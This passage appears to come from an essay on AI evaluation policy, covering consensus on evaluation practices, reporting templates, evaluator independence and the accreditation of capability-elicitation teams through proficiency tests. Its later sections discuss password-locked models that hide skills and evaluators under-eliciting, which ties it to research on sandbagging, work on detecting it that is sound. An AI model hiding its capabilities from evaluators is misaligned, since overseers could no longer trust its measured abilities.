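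AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) described the project as functionally a preregistered protocol, with participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. By June, the project had held a public consultation and issued its first guidance, which recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Individuals and organisations around the world signed an accompanying statement. According to a summary on social media, 121 people took part in two rounds and 27 of 32 practices reached consensus, with data splits and pilots among the contested ones. These figures are second-hand, so they warrant some caution.

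If the summary is right, the result is still compatible with the Network's view that tuning on the reported items is one of the most consequential mistakes in elicitation. The Network tells evaluators to use separate data only when they adjust the method. An evaluator who runs one fixed prompt and reports the score has tuned nothing, so making her set aside three-quarters of her items would only widen her margin of error. Similarly, a pilot makes sense before a run that costs $10,000, but an evaluator whose whole test costs $5 can run it and repeat it if something breaks.

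By the same logic, a rule could require anyone who tunes a method to report its score on items not used in the tuning. This rule is easier to defend than a compulsory split, and an auditor can check compliance from the same logs.

Whether a practice reaches consensus also depends on who takes part. Suppose 90% of academics support a practice but only 50% of developers' employees do. Support will be 82% on a panel with four academics for every developer employee, and 70% on a panel with equal numbers. If the threshold is 75%, only the first panel will adopt the practice. Results broken down by group are more useful to a regulator than a single count of agreed practices. In this project, readers of the digest could also volunteer to take part, which probably favoured people who already cared about standards.

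The significance of agreement in the Delphi study also depends on the list of proposals. *Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 paper on reporting, includes a systematic review of evaluation practices that informed the study. The paper acknowledges that the review may favour highly cited work and depended on subjective judgement, which the researchers tried to limit by having two people review each step. A review of publications will also tend to miss habits that evaluators pass on only in conversation. High agreement on such a list is good evidence that the published practices are widely accepted, but it can't show whether they are the ones that distinguish skilled evaluators from poor ones.

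### What a reporting template captures

Agreement is easier to reach on disclosure. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the Network's members want evaluators to describe each evaluation separately, including how they elicited the model's capabilities, and consider templates an effective aid. The members did not agree on how flexible a template should be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists similar things to document, including the system version, environment, elicitation procedure and success criteria.

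Several templates turn such lists into forms. McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in 2025 for reports on chemical and biological risks. It covers which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were active and how the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities. *Audit Cards* (2025) focuses on the circumstances of the test, under six headings: the auditor's identity, the scope of the evaluation, the methodology, access to resources, the integrity of the process and how others reviewed the evaluation. These details help readers judge the elicitation, because a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability if the evaluators had only a week and could only send prompts.

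Most of the published reports that *Audit Cards* examined omitted the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and what kind of access they had to the model. If a report doesn't describe access, a reader can't tell whether the team decided that fine-tuning was unnecessary or had no permission to try it.

*Evaluation Cards* applies its format to 101,843 existing results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At most 3% of the about 3.7 million possible pairings of a model with a benchmark have any result. Anyone comparing two models will often have to rely on scores from different teams, and needs to know how each team elicited them.

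A template exposes a fault only if it requires enough detail. In the earlier hacking example, a one-minute limit on commands lowered Team A's score. The entry "Scaffold: custom, with command line" would have hidden the problem. If the template had required every time limit, a reader who knew how long a network scan takes could have spotted it at once. The simplest way to provide this detail is to publish the code and transcripts, although for hacking and biology some of this material may have to go to a trusted reviewer instead.

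Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives replication as one reason to disclose methods. Replication also guards against false disclosures, since a form can be inaccurate even when every field is filled in. An auditor who reruns five tests with the published settings will soon find out if those settings don't produce the reported score.

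No template can list the ideas a team never had, but it can include a question about what the evaluators would have tried next with another 40 hours. A long list of promising changes would suggest that they stopped early. A blank entry from a team with a weak scaffold would be more worrying, because it would suggest that the team didn't know how to improve it.

### Do detailed rules freeze bad methods?

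Critics of detailed rules point out that elicitation changes quickly. A regulation written in 2023 might have required evaluators to ask for step-by-step reasoning, which does little for current models. A token cap that seemed generous in 2024 would hide much of what a 2026 model can do on long hacking tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 *Issue Brief*, which draws on interviews and workshops with staff at the forum's members, all large developers, offered its recommendations only as preliminary.

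Detailed rules can also encourage developers to do the least that counts as compliance. If a checklist requires "automatic prompt optimisation", a developer can comply by running one optimiser once on 35 items, even if it returns the prompt it started with. Developers also have a commercial reason not to try harder to elicit a dangerous capability, so they are likely to do only what the rule requires.

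A rule based on current practice could also require every company to follow methods that one company adopted for its own convenience. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* that companies that build and sell AI play a key part in designing and promoting evaluations, which policymakers then cite as if they were standards that experts had agreed on after deliberation.

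Supporters of standards can concede most of this and write rules that adjust to the model. "Raise the cap until the score stops improving, and publish the curve" should last longer than "Use a cap of 10 million tokens", which will date quickly. A standard can keep such requirements in its main text and put the numbers in an annex with an expiry date. NIST is also developing a more adaptable approach. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft with four stages for designing a custom assessment, meant for organisations that don't want to rely on one-size-fits-all tests.

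However, if organisations are free to design their own assessments, their results may not be comparable, and a developer can design an assessment that suits its model. The rules most worth making mandatory are probably those that prevent evaluators from fooling themselves or others, such as keeping the evaluation set untouched and logging discarded methods. These rules depend on statistics and record-keeping, so there is no reason to abandon them when a new kind of model appears.

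Apollo Research argues that most scientific and engineering fields go through a cycle in which exploratory research becomes rigorous standards, which can then support industry norms and laws. On that view, weak early standards are a temporary stage. The comparison is encouraging, but it assumes that the thing being measured changes slowly enough for standards to catch up, and language models change far faster than engineering materials such as steel did.

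### Auditing expertise

If detailed rules work badly, a regulator could require a competent team and leave the method to its judgement. The objection is that nobody outside the team can check that judgement. An evaluator who stopped too early can say she judged from experience that the search was finished, and an auditor with less experience has no good way to dispute this.

Evaluators' independence also matters, because an evaluator who stops early may be tired, mistaken or hoping for a job with the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators who are not owned or controlled by frontier AI companies, have no other significant business with them, and accept no payment that depends on what the evaluators find. The forum has also published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations.

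In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers, and it requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. He also objects that no such document can remove the pressure on an evaluator who needs the developer's permission to test its next model. Longer cooling-off periods and wider disclosure could close some of the gaps, but evaluators would still depend on the developer for future access unless a law guaranteed it or someone other than the developer chose the evaluator.

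Independence doesn't establish skill either. Laboratories that test food, water and building materials have a similar problem, because a customer can't tell from a certificate whether lead was measured well. They address it through accreditation. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, an outside body examines a laboratory's records and staff training, and watches staff carry out tests. It accredits the laboratory for particular kinds of test, so accreditation for lead in water doesn't cover pesticides. An elicitation team would probably need the flexible scope that some accreditors grant, which lets a laboratory update its methods within an agreed area without waiting for a new assessment.

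Accredited laboratories also have to compare their performance with that of others, usually through proficiency tests. An organiser sends every laboratory a sample whose content it knows, and scores each answer as

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*,

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and *σ* is the spread the organiser considers tolerable. A *z* between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction is a failure.

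An organiser could do the same for elicitation with password-locked models. Suppose a locked model scores 60% with its password and *σ* is 5 points. A team that gets 57% without the password has a *z* of −0.6 and passes, while one that gets 42% has a *z* of −3.6 and fails. High scores need different treatment from those in chemistry, because a team that reaches 76% may have taught the model something or found a better method than the organiser's. Including models with no hidden skill would help to separate these cases, because a team that mistakes teaching for elicitation will report large hidden skills in them too.

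A poor team can easily pass a short test. The table shows a team's chance of passing if it must recover the hidden skill in at least 80% of the locked models, assuming its results on different models are independent.

| Locked models in the test | Team that recovers a hidden skill 90% of the time | Team that recovers it 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 34% |
| 10 | 93% | 17% |
| 20 | 96% | 5% |

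The blue team in the UK's auditing games spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours on each. At that rate, a test with 20 models would take one person about 24 working weeks. Several smaller rounds spread over two or three years would be more practical, and would also show whether the team was keeping up with new models.

Teams may try harder when they know they are being tested. US rules for medical laboratories require staff to treat proficiency samples exactly like patients' samples and forbid them to send the samples elsewhere for a second opinion. An elicitation test would need similar rules. It would also help to give teams locked models without telling them.

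Planted skills may be easier to find than natural ones, so passing the test is stronger evidence that a candidate is not grossly incompetent than that the candidate is excellent. An organiser can widen the test by hiding faults in scaffolds as well as skills in models. The organiser could also use a model whose score a later team raised dramatically, provided that the candidates don't know how the team did it.

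Accreditation certifies a team, but a good team can still rush its work on a particular model. A regulator could therefore have a second team recheck a random sample of finished evaluations. If an evaluator under-elicits in three of its 20 reports, rechecking two of the 20 has a 28% chance of including at least one of those three, and rechecking five has a 60% chance.
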